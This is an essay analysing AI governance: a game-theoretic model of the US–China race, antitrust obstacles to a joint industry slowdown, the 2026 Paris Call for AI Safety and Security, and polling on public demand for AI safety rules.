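The most common official argument against stricter American rules is that they would benefit China. Trump has used it to reject new guardrails. Sacchi and Buzzelli note that Chinese officials described Amodei's proposal for a slowdown as an American attempt to hold China back.

A simple model shows why two countries might race even if both fear the result. Each can race or go slowly. A country that races alone gains g from its lead, and the other loses g by falling behind. Each country that races also creates danger that harms both by c. If g is larger than c, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If g is 6 and c is 4, both race, neither gets a lead, and each ends up 8 worse off than if both had gone slowly.

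Growing wealth should raise c, the loss from danger, through the wealth effect. But it may also raise g, the value of winning, since a lead in a more valuable technology brings more money and military power. If both double, the countries still race, and each now loses 16. Wealth ends this race only if it raises c faster than it raises g.

The American public seems less committed than its government to the AI race with China. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69 percent agreed that staying ahead of China is important, but Claims Journal points out that the poll doesn't show how people rank this against safety. The AP-NORC poll gives some idea, since about eight in ten gave high priority to keeping AI under human control and fewer than half gave it to competing with China.

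Companies face the same problem with one another, and American antitrust law makes it harder for them to solve it by agreement. The law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit output, and a joint slowdown might count as such an agreement. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said safety work did not have to wait for one.

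Altman may be right about most safety work. Companies that share test results aren't restricting their output, and the legal risk is greatest if they agree on how fast to build. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that bound every company would avoid the antitrust risk, because the companies wouldn't need to make an agreement with each other. It would also protect a careful company from being undercut, as common limits on CFCs did for DuPont.

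No such international law exists. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, set a deadline for its cuts and restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

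The public may not push governments much further toward international regulation of AI. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people in five of the seven countries preferred international regulation to national regulation. The exceptions were the United States and China, the two countries whose agreement matters most. People in the United States had no clear preference, and people in China preferred national rules.

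### Is demand or lawmaking the weaker link?

In the United States, the main difficulty seems to be turning public demand for AI safety into rules. Support for independent standards is already at 86 percent, so higher incomes could hardly raise it much. Higher incomes also wouldn't give voters a party they trust on AI, or make either government less worried about the other.

A skeptic could reply that the public doesn't really want AI safety, because people who feared for human survival would not rank AI below a dozen other issues. On this view, politicians are right to give the ranking more weight than the 86 percent. The objection has some merit, because nobody knows how much people would pay for safety, and their preference for it looked milder in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment than in the polls.

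But Americans did act on their concerns in local votes against data centers, where they could vote on the issue without basing their choice of senator on it. Data centers raise electricity bills and spoil views, so those votes are weak evidence of how much people fear extinction. California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters, lets citizens put proposed laws on the ballot. A measure requiring independent safety standards, with the expected cost printed beside it, would be a much better test of how much safety people want than another poll.
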